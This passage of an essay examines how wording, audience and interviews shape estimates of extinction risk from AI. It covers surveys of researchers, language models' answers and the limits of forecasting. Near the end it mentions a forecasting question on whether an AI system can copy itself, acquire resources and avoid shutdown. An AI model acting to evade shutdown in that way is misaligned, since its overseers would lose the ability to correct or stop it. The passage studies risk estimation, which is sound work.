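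Neither answer is obviously right. When people answer in percentages, 1% feels like the smallest reasonable answer, so someone who thinks AI is about as likely to kill everyone as lightning is to kill him might still say 1% or 2%. But examples such as lightning also suggest that the answer should be tiny. The graduates probably had no settled estimate and made one up using the scale they were given.

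Even AI researchers' answers to questions about dates show the same weakness. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely machines were to outperform people at every task by certain years, and others when the chance would reach a given level. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away.

Who answers can matter as much as the wording. Before a public event at Harvard University on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience a question that closely followed the first version in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried about the subject already. The organisers also added a remark about AI development being unimpeded and offered ranges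 instead of a blank space. More than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from the wording.

An interview is a poor way to get a stable number. Goldfine asked for a probability just after the conversation had covered the race to build superintelligence, and nobody mentioned the odds of anything else for comparison. People also tend to choose round percentages when speaking. Someone might type 0.4% into a form after an hour of thought, but that would sound strange over the phone. All of this probably pushes spoken estimates up.

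Bankman-Fried may be less suggestible than most people because he is a former trader and is used to thinking in odds. Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might reduce the effect of examples. They also found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, so a few examples of rare events would probably not have cut those numbers drastically. A list of lightning deaths would probably not have taken Bankman-Fried from 25% to one in a million, but it might have taken him to 10%, the bottom of his range.

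Goldfine could have tested the answer by asking the question in another form. The chance of tossing two heads in a row is 25%, but some people who readily say "25%" would hesitate to say that humanity will die out if two coins land heads. He could also have asked Bankman-Fried to divide 100 points among several futures, including uploading, as Grace and colleagues asked their respondents to do. Consistent answers would have shown that Bankman-Fried had a settled opinion, though not that it was correct.

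### What AI models answer

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models the first version of the 2023 question, word for word. He reported in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) that their median answer was 10% and that the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 70%. Bankman-Fried's 25% is within the researchers' range but above the models' range.

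The agreement among the 241 models is not much evidence that 10% is right, because they learned from much of the same writing, including reports of earlier surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk can't tell whether this is because they understand the danger better. Giving models extra time to reason hardly changed their best guesses.

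Kauk asked each model the same question five times. By his measure of reliability, nearly half of the variation between single answers was noise from one attempt to the next, and averaging five answers removed most of that noise. Nobody has asked Bankman-Fried the question repeatedly in this way. People may well be steadier than models because they remember what they said last time, but a single answer from a person presumably contains some noise too.

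Specialised AI forecasters may not be a better source. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that they are now about as good as skilled humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in the summer of 2026. But the outcomes of ordinary questions are known within months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago on conditional questions, such as what will happen to the economy if a certain party wins an election. The chance of catastrophe given AGI is also a conditional question, and a much harder one.

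### Can anyone check such a number?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar events have happened, but humanity has never built a superintelligence, and people disagree about which past events resemble it. An astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they compared to feelings dressed up as numbers.

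A forecaster's personal judgement can still be good without a long list of identical cases. Shapira points out that people bet successfully on events that have never happened before, and that some are consistently better at it than others. But people identify good forecasters by checking hundreds of predictions against results, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions. A forecaster can be excellent on questions where the answer is usually between 10% and 90% and still be unable to tell a risk of 3% from one of 0.03%.

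Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which forecast is better, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to compare them. Survival would favour the superforecasters' 0.4% over a 25% forecast for the same period, but only slightly, because it is the likelier outcome under both. It is 1.33 times as probable under the lower estimate (0.996 / 0.75), so someone who began by finding the two equally credible should end up 57% confident in the lower one. Distinguishing the superforecasters' 0.4% from the experts' 3% would be harder still. An observer would have to see about 113 separate Earths all survive the century to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

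The usual reply is that people can't avoid these probabilities by declining to state them. As Telling the Future puts it, anyone who makes a decision is "implicitly forecasting what's likely to happen". Suppose a government could require outside tests that would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, at a cost equal to a thousandth of what extinction would destroy. The tests are worth it if the risk is above 1%. A minister who refuses them is acting as if the risk is lower, even if he has never stated a number. By this calculation, the tournament's experts should support the tests and its superforecasters should oppose them.

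*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly accepts that no objective probability is available but argues that experts' subjective estimates should still help to set priorities. This argument seems right, though limited, because a minister who ignored the estimates would have to rely on some other judgement, probably his own, which would be no better tested.

But the reply doesn't make the numbers more accurate, and often a government doesn't need them. If the tests cost a hundred times less, they would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.01%, and almost everyone in the surveys and the tournament could support them. Narayanan and Kapoor favour such policies, which make sense across a wide range of beliefs. They also argue that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Their case is strongest against expensive measures, such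 as a long halt to AI development, that would be wise at a 25% risk but foolish at 0.4%. Yet a government that decides against a halt is also relying on a disputed belief.

The participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers will conclude that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.
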